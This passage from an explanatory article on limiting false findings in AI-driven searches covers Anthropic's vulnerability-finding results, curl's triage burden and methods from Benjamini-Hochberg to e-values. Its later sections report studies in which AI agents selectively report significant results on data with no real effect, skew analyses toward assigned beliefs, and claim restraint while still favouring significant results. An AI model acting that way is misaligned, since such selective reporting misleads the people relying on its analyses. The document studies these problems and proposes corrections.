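| October 8 | over 29,000 | about 6,000 | about 21% |
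| November 2 | 37,966 | 6,376 | 17% |

The October figures come from Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The later rows include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview alone does not account for the rise since May. In the few weeks before November 2, the list grew by up to 9,000 candidates, while reviewers checked a few hundred.

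On November 2, Anthropic (2026) reported a true positive rate of 94.2%, since the firms had confirmed as real 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings in the confirmed total. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for instance because it sits in code that an attacker cannot normally reach. It is reasonable to count both kinds in a measure of whether the model is right, because neither is false, but a maintainer who receives one may have nothing to do.

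Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms because it learns what the maintainers think only after they have read the report. It calls the rate one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches (released fixes) more reliable, though patches take longer to appear. By November 2 it knew of 629 patches for 5,087 reported findings.

The rate also leaves out most of what maintainers received. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 findings without the independent check, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. According to the dashboard, these may include false positives. A firm reviewed the other 1,862 (37%) before maintainers received them. The 94.2% therefore describes a reviewed subset of the model's output, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the typical report that maintainers receive.

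Anthropic also had trouble counting duplicates. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, because Anthropic had discovered that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them. Some maintainers had presumably received the same bug from Anthropic more than once.

### What outside critics found

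Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Nearly five months into Project Glasswing, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of 26,153 candidates, 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger marked 202 of those as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the 91.4% true positive rate that Anthropic was claiming at the time.

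The 245 withdrawals are limited evidence of false alarms. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn when it retracts the finding, but also when the finding duplicates a known issue or an edit to the details creates a new entry. Some of the withdrawn findings may have been false, but the ledger did not show how many. The number of fixes is low partly because maintainers need time to write them.

Garrity also found counts that should have matched but did not. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger listed 202, and the main ledger had 82 CVE entries while a separate CVE list had 70. Anthropic withholds some details until a finding's disclosure window closes, normally 90 days after it notifies the maintainers, which may explain part of the difference. The mismatch makes Anthropic's totals harder to rely on, but it does not show that the findings were wrong.

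The comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms had also downgraded many findings in May. Some of this difference would occur with any imperfect rater, because Anthropic prioritises findings that the model rates highly, which favours those it overrated and leaves out those it underrated.

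Selection cannot explain everything, however. In the curl batch, the team lowered the ratings of 41 of the 45 supposed vulnerabilities, counting those it rejected entirely. Even if all 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs were vulnerabilities, overestimates would still outnumber underestimates by almost two to one.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May figures as a whole. He noted that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs reported to them. Anthropic said the count was low because most of the reports were recent, maintainers were overloaded, and it missed some fixes that maintainers released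 without an announcement.

Five months later, 12% of all reported findings had a known patch. Many of the reports were also recent, so the low share does not show that the findings were false, but it provides little independent evidence that they mattered. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding and reveals the finding itself after the disclosure window closes. Outsiders cannot check whether a finding was right until it is revealed, when they can also confirm that the company did not alter it in the meantime.

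### Too many correct reports

curl's main problem changed from reports of nonexistent flaws in 2025 to a large number of reports in 2026 about mostly genuine defects, few of them urgent. Stenberg considers the second problem much harder. A team can close a report once it recognizes that the flaw is made up, and can stop rewarding people who send such reports. A correct report about a minor flaw still takes time to read and understand, and AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines. Stenberg also doesn't think curl can ignore reports just because AI produced them, since some describe real vulnerabilities that would put users at risk.

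curl received about ten new reports a day for several days in mid-October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. In response, the project has required people since October 26 to post suspected LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones remain private. Stenberg says that over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below HIGH. He says each report still takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. The drawback is that attackers can read about minor vulnerabilities a little before users get the fix.

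The team also considered dismissing LOW vulnerabilities altogether, but decided against it because the CVE programme has an appeals process. If curl refuses to issue an entry for a real vulnerability, somebody else can issue one instead.

Anthropic's reviewers face a similar backlog. In May some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write patches. OSS Scanner lets willing projects skip the queue for human review, so the maintainers check the findings instead of Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified high and critical reports. curl has one of the better-organised security teams in open source but still took almost two weeks to publish verdicts on its 45 findings.

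Waiting to report bugs is also risky, because other people are running similar searches. VulnCheck had warned in an earlier post that other researchers, and perhaps attackers, would find many of the same bugs before Anthropic reported them. Garrity later counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic told them. All 18 were correct when the model found them.

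curl has since received fewer reports. Stenberg counted eight new ones for the week in his email of November 21, 2026. None was a vulnerability, but because they were already on the public tracker, the team could relabel them as ordinary bugs with almost no extra work.

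## Limiting the false share in a fixed batch of findings

curl's team learned that four of its 45 OSS Scanner findings described no real defect only by checking all of them. Statisticians have methods for limiting the share of false findings before anybody reads the list. The standard ones apply to a fixed batch, which means that the searcher decides what to test before seeing any results.

These methods start from p-values, where a p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong as that observed if there were no real problem. Researchers commonly report anything with a p-value of 5% or less. That may be tolerable for a single test, since a sound item has at most a one in 20 chance of being reported as a problem. But in a search of 100,000 items, 99,900 of them sound, the same rule produces about 5,000 false findings. Even if the search also catches all 100 real problems,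 98% of the reported findings are false.

### Avoiding every error or limiting their share

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding to at most 5% across 100,000 tests, an agent would report only findings with p-values of 0.0000005 or less. The correction works regardless of how the tests are related, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. It suits systems in which a single false finding would do serious harm, such as one that automatically locks the account of anyone it flags.

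This is stricter than necessary for a list that a person will check anyway. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the expected share of false findings in the list instead, in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). One of their examples was screening chemicals for possible drugs. Researchers want as many candidates as possible and can accept some false leads, but too many would burden the follow-up work. A person reviewing a queue of AI findings is in much the same position.

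The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected proportion of reported findings that are false, with the proportion counted as zero when nothing is reported. In a collection with no real problems, every finding is false, so the FDR equals the chance of reporting anything. If the FDR is limited to 10%, a search of such a collection reports nothing at least 90% of the time.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

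The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the limit, q, before looking at the results.
2. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
3. Give each p-value its own cutoff, which is its rank × q ÷ m.
4. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its cutoff. Report that item and every item ranked before it.

With ten tests and a limit of 10%, the cutoffs rise in steps of 0.01:

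| Rank | P-value | Cutoff | At or below the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure reports five findings. The Bonferroni correction at the same 10% applies the first cutoff, 0.01, to every test and reports two. The procedure reports every finding up to the largest rank whose p-value meets its cutoff, so it would still report the third finding if that p-value were 0.032, which is above the third cutoff.

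The procedure picks the longest list whose estimated false share stays within the limit. If all m items were sound, a threshold of t would flag m × t of them on average. A threshold of 0.049 therefore gives an estimate of 0.49 false findings, or 9.8% of the five reported. Raising the threshold to 0.07 would add a sixth finding, but the estimate would rise to 0.7 false findings, or 11.7% of the six.

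A plain 5% threshold would have selected the same five items. If the search had also covered 90 more items, all with p-values above 0.1, the plain threshold would still select five, although 100 sound items would produce about five p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoffs would shrink tenfold, and only the item with a p-value of 0.001 would remain.

When the procedure reports R findings, its cutoff is R times Bonferroni's, so its advantage over Bonferroni is largest when there are many real effects to find. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 tests that each had a real effect to detect, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and the procedure detected 65%. The advantage is smaller when real effects are rare, as they are in most exhaustive searches.

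### Tests that depend on each other

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure keeps the FDR at or below q when the tests are independent. Findings from one AI search are rarely independent because, for example, the same clause appears in many pairs and the same model judges every pair.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extends the proof to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, the condition is that a higher p-value for one sound item never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. A vaguely worded clause that makes all its pairs look suspicious together seems to fit, but the condition would be hard to verify for a whole search.

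For any other kind of dependence, they divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With ten tests the divisor is 2.93, which lowers a 10% limit to 3.4%. In the example above, the corrected procedure reports one finding, fewer than Bonferroni. With 100,000 tests the divisor is about 12, which makes real findings much harder to detect in order to protect against patterns of dependence that may never occur.

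### Turning suspicion scores into p-values

The main practical obstacle is that AI searches don't produce p-values. A model might report 95% confidence that two clauses conflict, or rate the pair nine out of ten for suspicion. Neither number shows how often pairs that don't conflict get the same score. If a fifth of them do, a score of nine is very weak evidence of a conflict.

The solution is to run the search on items already known to be sound and see how they score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied a formula for this. Written for scores where higher means more suspicious, it is:

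p = (1 + number of sound items scoring at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of sound items in the calibration set, none of which must have been used to build or tune the scoring system. Suppose the set has 999 pairs of clauses and four of them score at least as high as the new pair. The new pair's p-value is then 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005.

The formula works because a new item that is sound and comes from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The scores don't have to be accurate or mean anything in particular. A poor scoring system produces few small p-values, so the list is short.

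That list may well be empty. In the University of South Florida search, the cheap model kept or rejected each pair without ranking them, and it kept 2.4% of the sound ones. Every pair it kept would therefore get the same p-value, about 0.024, and no threshold could separate the real contradictions from the false alarms. To report all 556 flagged pairs at a limit of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would need p-values of 0.0026 or less, so it would report nothing. That would spare the reviewer a list that was 91% false, but it would also discard all 50 planted contradictions.

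Comparing every item with the same calibration set makes the p-values dependent. If the set contains unusually few high-scoring items, every p-value comes out too low. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main challenge in using conformal p-values to control the FDR. Bates and colleagues proved that if the sound items are independent, the dependence between p-values is positive, so the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds. Pairs that share a clause are not independent, so the proof does not strictly cover a contradiction search.

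Other common methods do exceed their nominal error rates. Fisher's combination test pools all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any problem. Its nominal 5% error rate rises to 20.5% when there are three times as many searched items as calibration items.

### How many sound items a large search needs

Suppose a search of 100,000 items is to report 90 findings at an FDR of 10%. The p-value cutoff at rank 90 is 90 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00009. The smallest p-value that n calibration items can produce is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the search needs at least 11,111 calibration items. With that minimum, each finding still has to score higher than every calibration item.

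*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives a general rule that n should be around m ÷ (q × k) to do about as well as if one knew exactly how sound items score, where k is the number of real problems strong enough to detect. The rule also gives 11,111 for 90 such problems, and it gives a million if there is only one.

In some fields, sound items take almost no extra work to obtain. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies that tested about 3.3 million bright spots in telescope data and used a similar number of dark spots from the same data as the reference. Rulebooks and codebases have no equivalent of the dark spots, so someone has to establish that the items are sound. At five minutes each, checking 11,111 items would take about 926 hours. Reviewing the 1,089 findings from the earlier worked example (90 real and 999 false) would take 91 hours at the same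 speed. For a single search, calibration would take about ten times as long as the review it was meant to shorten.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the highest-scoring items in the calibration set, because the p-value of a high-scoring finding depends on how many sound items score higher. They could draw 11,111 items at random, score them all and check perhaps the top 120, which would take ten hours. At a base rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain about 11 real problems. Any that scored too low to be checked would barely affect the p-values of high-scoring findings.

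Reviewers can't skip the check altogether. If one real problem stays at the top of the calibration set, every finding that scores below it has a p-value of at least 2 ÷ 11,112, or 0.00018, which is twice the cutoff for 90 findings. The list could then shrink to almost nothing.

A calibration set of the minimum size also gives an unreliable cutoff, because the cutoff depends on the highest-scoring item alone. Bates and colleagues show that the true false positive rate varies from one calibration set to another. The relative spread is roughly 1 ÷ √(n × threshold), where n is the number of items in the set. For 11,111 items and a threshold of 0.00009, the spread is about 100%, and about one set in seven would give a cutoff that flags more than twice as many sound items as intended. Reducing the spread to 10% would take about 1.1 million items.

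They also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the smallest possible p-value becomes about 4.6 ÷ n, so the same search would need roughly 51,000 sound items.

### Decoys

Another approach is to plant decoys, which are items known to be sound, among the real items and count how many decoys the search reports. Sami and colleagues planted contradictions for the opposite purpose, to measure how many real problems the search would miss.

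Decoys are standard in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Software identifies the protein fragments in a sample by comparing measurements with a database of known fragments, called targets. Researchers add fragments with shuffled or reversed sequences, which should not occur in the sample. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, describe the usual rule. Sort all the matches by score and take the longest list for which

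(decoys + 1) ÷ targets ≤ q

and then report only the targets. At a limit of 10%, a list with 90 targets may contain up to eight decoys. A list without any decoys needs at least ten targets.

The rule controls the FDR if a wrong match is at least as likely to involve a decoy as a target. In a document search, this means the model must be at least as likely to flag a decoy pair as it is to flag an ordinary pair with no contradiction. The model would not flag a parking clause paired with a pensions clause, so using such pairs as decoys would make the list appear to contain fewer false findings than it does.

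Preliminary filtering can also spoil the comparison. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, warn that when a first search narrows the database, it may remove decoys and targets at different rates. The retrieval step in a contradiction search could cause the same problem if it drops artificial pairs more often than natural ones.

Wen and colleagues tested whether proteomics software keeps the FDR within its stated limit by adding further false fragments without identifying them to the software. Tools for an older type of measurement generally did, but none of the three tested for a newer type, data-independent acquisition, did so consistently. On one dataset, the protein list from a tool called EncyclopeDIA had an estimated false share of 6.7% to 9.1% at a nominal limit of 1%. Many earlier validation studies had missed such failures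 because they used formulas that could not establish that the FDR was under control. Since errors this large can occur in a mature field with a proven rule, a new AI search tool that advertises a 1% FDR needs independent testing too.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) applied decoys to audits of language models. Their procedure, JANUS, looks for properties of test questions, such as the number of lookups required, that go with unusually high or low error rates. It makes decoys by shuffling the labels that show which questions have a property. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions, JANUS and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected the same six patterns.

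JANUS did worse when there was nothing to find. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors among the questions, so that any pattern was due to chance. The decoy step still selected something in 10% to 23% of runs, compared with 5% to 7% for Benjamini-Hochberg at the same nominal 10% level. JANUS leaves out the "+ 1" in the proteomics rule, so if no decoy passes, it estimates that none of the findings are false. In the worst case, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the rate from 23% to 10%. A second check on separate questions brought all the rates below 9%. Repantis and colleagues say the method does not guarantee FDR control.

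### A probability for each finding

FDR describes a whole list, but a reviewer usually wants to know about the finding on the screen. The local false discovery rate, or local FDR, is the probability that a particular finding is false given its score. It comes from Bayes' theorem, with the exact score in place of a simple flag:

local FDR = (1 − base rate) × f₀ ÷ ((1 − base rate) × f₀ + base rate × f₁)

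Here f₀ is how often sound items get that score and f₁ is how often real problems do. Suppose 0.02% of sound items and 10% of real problems get a score of 95. Among 100,000 items with 100 real problems, about 20 sound items and 10 real problems would get that score, so a finding with this score has a local FDR of 67%.

The expected false share of a list is the average local FDR of its findings, so a list with a low average can still include findings that are probably false. For example, a list with 80 findings at 2% and ten at 74% averages 10%. A reviewer who reads from the top would be better off stopping after the first 80, but the FDR of the whole list doesn't show that.

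However, the formula requires the base rate and the typical scores of real problems, whereas a conformal p-value requires only sound items. When problems are rare, there are few examples from which to estimate either. Mary and Roquain note that such methods need strong assumptions about the data to work properly.

### When reference data are scarce

Conformal p-values compare every item with one shared reference set, but some searches need separate reference data for each item. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, cite suggested guidelines of about 10,000 reference samples per test for 1,000 tests at an FDR of 5%. They developed a method for searches where far fewer samples are available.

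For each item, Perets and Mannor count how many reference samples look at least as extreme. They calculate how likely that count would be for a sound item and for a real problem, and combine the two into a local FDR. The method can also pool information across similar items, so an item surrounded by likely problems counts as more suspicious. The usual practice is instead to turn the count into an estimated p-value and treat it as exact. With six samples, the smallest possible estimate is 1/7, or 14%, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% can never report anything.

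They propose two ways to choose the list. The first uses the shared information to preselect items, then reports as many as it can while keeping the average local FDR within the limit. They prove that this controls the FDR even if the assumed similarities are wrong. The second compares each item's count with its mirror image (one out of six becomes five out of six). A sound item is equally likely to have either count, so the mirror images serve as decoys. The second method can find more, but its guarantee is only approximate in the form they tested.

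Their main test used ten datasets from ADBench, a collection for testing anomaly detectors. They took 1,000 points from each, simulated which points were anomalies and how strong the evidence was, and ran each method in 400 configurations. With the limit set at 10%, both new rules kept the average false share well below it, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with estimated p-values substantially exceeded it. The simulated p-values of sound items followed the distribution that the method assumes, so the test doesn't cover cases where that assumption fails.

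The other test used 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a model's answer beats a standard one. A finding was a prompt on which other models reliably beat the standard answer. Six models supplied the evidence and the majority result of six others served as the answer key:

| Method | Findings | False share | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg with a rough substitute for p-values | 48 | 2.1% | 9.2% |
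| Average local FDR | 167 | 4.2% | 31.2% |
| Mirror images | 168 | 4.2% | 31.5% |

The comparison method could report only prompts on which all six models won. The new rules added about 120 prompts with at least one loss, and the list remained accurate. But the figures imply that about 510 of the 805 prompts, or 63%, were real findings according to the answer key, so a random selection would have been only about 37% false. The result is therefore weak evidence about searches in which one item in 1,000 has a problem.

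The method also got the base rate wrong, estimating that 79% of the prompts were not real findings when the answer key implies 37%. This overestimate made the method stricter than necessary. An underestimate would have let more false findings through.

### Calibration data that do not match

Conformal p-values and decoys both assume that the known sound items behave like the sound items in the search. Suppose a company calibrates its contradiction checker on staff policies and then uses it on contracts, which contain more exceptions and cross-references. A threshold that flags 0.009% of sound policy pairs might flag 0.1% of sound contract pairs. A search of 100,000 pairs would then produce about 100 false findings instead of nine. With 81 real findings, the false share would be 55%, while the company would still be promising 10%.

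Nothing in the list would reveal the error. Mary and Roquain write that a wrong assumption about how sound items score can be disastrous for the FDR. The calibration items can easily differ from the rest of the collection by accident, because the items people already know to be sound tend to be the ones they look at most often. The best safeguard is to draw the calibration items at random from the collection the agent will search. Replacing the model or changing its instructions also changes the scores, so each new version needs a new calibration run.

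### A good average and a bad batch

The FDR is an average over many hypothetical searches, so the false share in a given batch can be much higher. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. They shuffled the labels in thousands of biological datasets so that there was nothing real to find, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. In data on chemical changes to DNA, the procedure reported nothing in more than 95% of datasets, as intended. But in some of the rest, it reported up to 20% of everything tested as findings, because the measurements were strongly correlated and one coincidence affected thousands of them. In data on small molecules, the worst cases reached about 85%.

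AI searches are prone to the same problem because one misunderstanding can affect many items. For example, an overlooked protection was behind many of the code-scanner alerts that Guan and colleagues examined. If 200 similar findings share a cause, they can all be wrong, though a reviewer may assume from their number that at least some are right.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee, an upper limit on the actual false share of a batch that holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The limit applies to every possible threshold at once, so users can look at the results before deciding where to stop. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, someone who sets the target false share at 5%, finds the list too short and raises it to 10% loses the guarantee. The new bounds still require the calibration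 items to match the searched ones.

### Trivial and serious findings count the same

FDR counts findings without regard to their importance. Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons. At the 5% level, Bonferroni kept three results, one about allergic reactions and two about bleeding. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure added a fourth, a reduction in deaths. That was the most important result, but the procedure included it only because its p-value was small enough.

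In an AI search, a large number of easy, correct findings can keep the overall false share low even when the serious findings are wrong. A list with 90 correct reports of minor inconsistencies and ten false reports of serious fraud has a false share of 10%, although every fraud report is false. Running the procedure separately for each level of severity avoids this, but each level then has fewer findings and needs stronger evidence. An organisation can also weight findings by how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

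The result also depends on what counts as a real problem. curl's OSS Scanner batch would have met a 10% limit as a list of bugs, but not as a list of vulnerabilities. Anyone promising a low FDR has to specify what they are claiming about each item and use a calibration set that matches that claim. To control false reports of vulnerabilities, the calibration set would have to include plenty of ordinary bugs.

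All these methods also assume that the tests are fixed in advance, but an agent often uses one result to decide what to examine next. For agents that look for unusual behaviour in AI models, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) replaces p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence better suited to such searches.

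## Limiting false findings when the agent chooses what to test next

Suppose a company asks an agent to look for irregularities in a year of expense claims. The agent first tests whether late claims are unusually large, and finds nothing. While reading the results, it notices that one of the company's 40 offices has many claims just under the approval limit. It uses the same claims to test that office and gets a p-value of 0.01.

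The agent ran two tests and reported the second accurately, but it would have tested any other office that looked odd. If nothing is wrong at any of the 40 offices and their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.01 or less is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths because the analyst follows only one path, but different data would have led to another. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't correct for this because it requires the number of tests. A count of two is too low because it leaves out the tests that the agent might have run, and nobody listed those.

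Even a mild preference for strong results can raise the rate of false findings. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can report either of two analyses. It picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. If there is no real effect, the agent reports the first analysis half the time, and 9.75% of those reports have a p-value of 5% or less. That is nearly twice the expected 5%, although the agent fabricated nothing.

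### Searching data that contain no effect

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, tested eleven language models for false findings. They took real data from sources such as Amazon and Formula 1 and randomly labelled each customer, product or driver as treated or untreated. The treatment did nothing, so any significant effect was a false finding.

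Each model analysed 240 of these experiments. It had ten rounds to choose which background information to adjust for, such as a customer's earlier purchases, and it received the estimated effect and p-value after every round. It then reported to an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant.

| When the model fixed its analysis | False positives, by model | All models together |
|---|---|---|
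| After seeing results on the complete data | 9.6% to 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Before seeing each new batch of data | 5.4% to 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Before seeing any results | – | 7.5% |

The middle row uses a rule that He and colleagues call Lock Before Reveal. They split the data into ten batches. The model must finalise its analysis of each batch before it receives that batch's results, which count permanently towards the final estimate. It can use those results to improve its analysis of later batches, but it can't reanalyse earlier ones.

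Searching under this rule produced no more false positives than not searching. Both rates were somewhat above 5%, so something other than the search must explain the excess. The researchers then reran the analyses that the models had proposed under the rule, this time on the complete data, and kept the most significant. The rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, so the analyses themselves were not the problem.

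Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive in 40% of experiments. The increase here was much smaller, presumably because all ten analyses estimated the same effect from the same data and so gave similar results. An agent that can also choose which effect to look for has far more chances to find a false positive. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An agent asked to find something wrong in a company's records may face similar pressure.

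### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Other 2026 studies gave many AI analysts the same data and question to see how much their conclusions would vary. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), the analysts tested one claim on each of three datasets. The claims concerned racial bias among football referees, the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and television news and political views. The researchers varied the language model and the instructions, which ranged from sceptical of the claim to openly encouraging a search for supporting results.

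An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses as methodologically sound and rejected more than half of those written under the most encouraging instructions. Among the accepted analyses, the share supporting the claim still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most encouraging instructions. In the programming data, for example, analysts encouraged to find support removed unusual observations more often.

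In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a much milder prompt, which described a belief in a short paragraph and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. When asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents given opposing beliefs reported different effects, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao et al. shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

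The agents worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each. In the first round, the two sides had nearly identical results. The gap widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when it chose one of its 100 models to report.

Reviewers could not reliably spot the problem from the final reports. Across the study's four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports (86%). Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority of the experts accepted 31. Each choice may have been reasonable, so checking a report's soundness does not reveal how many alternatives the agent discarded.

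Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a result with those of alternative analyses. They logged thousands of analyses of the immigration question and kept the 4,392 that passed review, of which 71% estimated a negative effect. Their m-value measures how extreme a reported result is within such a collection, so a value of 0.05 puts it among the most extreme 5%. The collection cost about $100 to produce, but its contents depend on which beliefs the researchers give the agents. Gunsilius and colleagues object that giving agents a more extreme belief could make the same result look typical.

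The agents in both studies ran on older models. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the newest models seem to resist being steered by an assigned belief. But their results on data with no effects show that this resistance does not prevent selective reporting.

### Rerunning the agent to correct a result

If an agent has already searched freely, it may still be possible to correct its p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and run it many times on random subsets of the data, then count how often it chooses the same analysis again. The correction is:

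corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | its p-value is at least as small as the reported one) ÷ P(agent chooses the analysis)

If the agent is twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looks this good, the method raises a p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, the method brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. On one real dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a result is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

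The method suits narrow questions better than exhaustive searches because it requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often. An agent told to "find me something interesting" may report something different every time. Rerunning the agent is also slow. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it.

### E-values as bets

E-values let an agent look at its results and decide what to do next without losing the statistical guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if there is no real problem. It can be understood as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting that the problem is real. If it isn't, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to profit.

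Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot recommends its maker's products in more than 20% of shopping answers. The auditor starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each new answer. If the answer recommends one of the maker's products, the money doubles. If not, the auditor loses a quarter of it. When the true rate is exactly 20%, the average result of a bet is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

At any lower rate, the auditor loses money on average. If 12 of the first 30 answers recommend the maker's products, the auditor ends up with about $23 (2¹² × 0.75¹⁸), so the e-value is about 23. If only six do, the auditor ends up with about six cents, an e-value of 0.06.

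When the suspicion is wrong, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how long the auditor keeps betting, so the auditor can check the total after every answer and stop at any time. With an ordinary p-value, an auditor who recalculates after every answer and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will produce a false finding much more than 5% of the time.

E-values from successive data can be multiplied, just as money multiplies when the winnings from one bet are staked on the next. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) explains that this is valid if, when there is no real problem, the new e-value still averages at most 1 whatever the earlier one was. An e-value of 3 from one set of answers and 8 from a fresh set combine to give 24. If both came from the same answers, multiplying them would count the same evidence twice. Averaging them is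 always valid, and gives 5.5.

The auditor may also use earlier answers to decide whether to change the size of the bet or move on to another suspicion. The auditor only has to place each bet before seeing the answer that decides it. Lock Before Reveal applies the same principle to batches of data.

### The e-BH rule

An agent that tests many suspicions still needs to limit the false share of its list. Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. For K hypotheses and an FDR limit of α, the agent sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least

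K ÷ (α × k)

and reports the top k hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, the cutoff is 1,000 ÷ k:

| Findings reported | Smallest e-value needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |

A single discovery therefore requires an e-value of at least 1,000, but ten discoveries require e-values of at least 100 each. If the chatbot's true rate is 40%, the auditor would typically need about 66 answers to reach 1,000 and 44 to reach 100.

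The proof starts from the fact that if the rule reports R findings, each has an e-value of at least K ÷ (α × R). Each false finding therefore adds 1 ÷ R, which is at most α × its e-value ÷ K, to the false share of the list. At most K hypotheses have no real problem, and their e-values average at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

This argument doesn't require the e-values to be independent, so e-BH needs no correction for dependence. For 100 tests, that correction would divide the Benjamini-Hochberg limit by about 5.2. E-BH is therefore useful when an agent's suspicions overlap. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the guarantee still holds if the searcher uses the results to decide when to stop.

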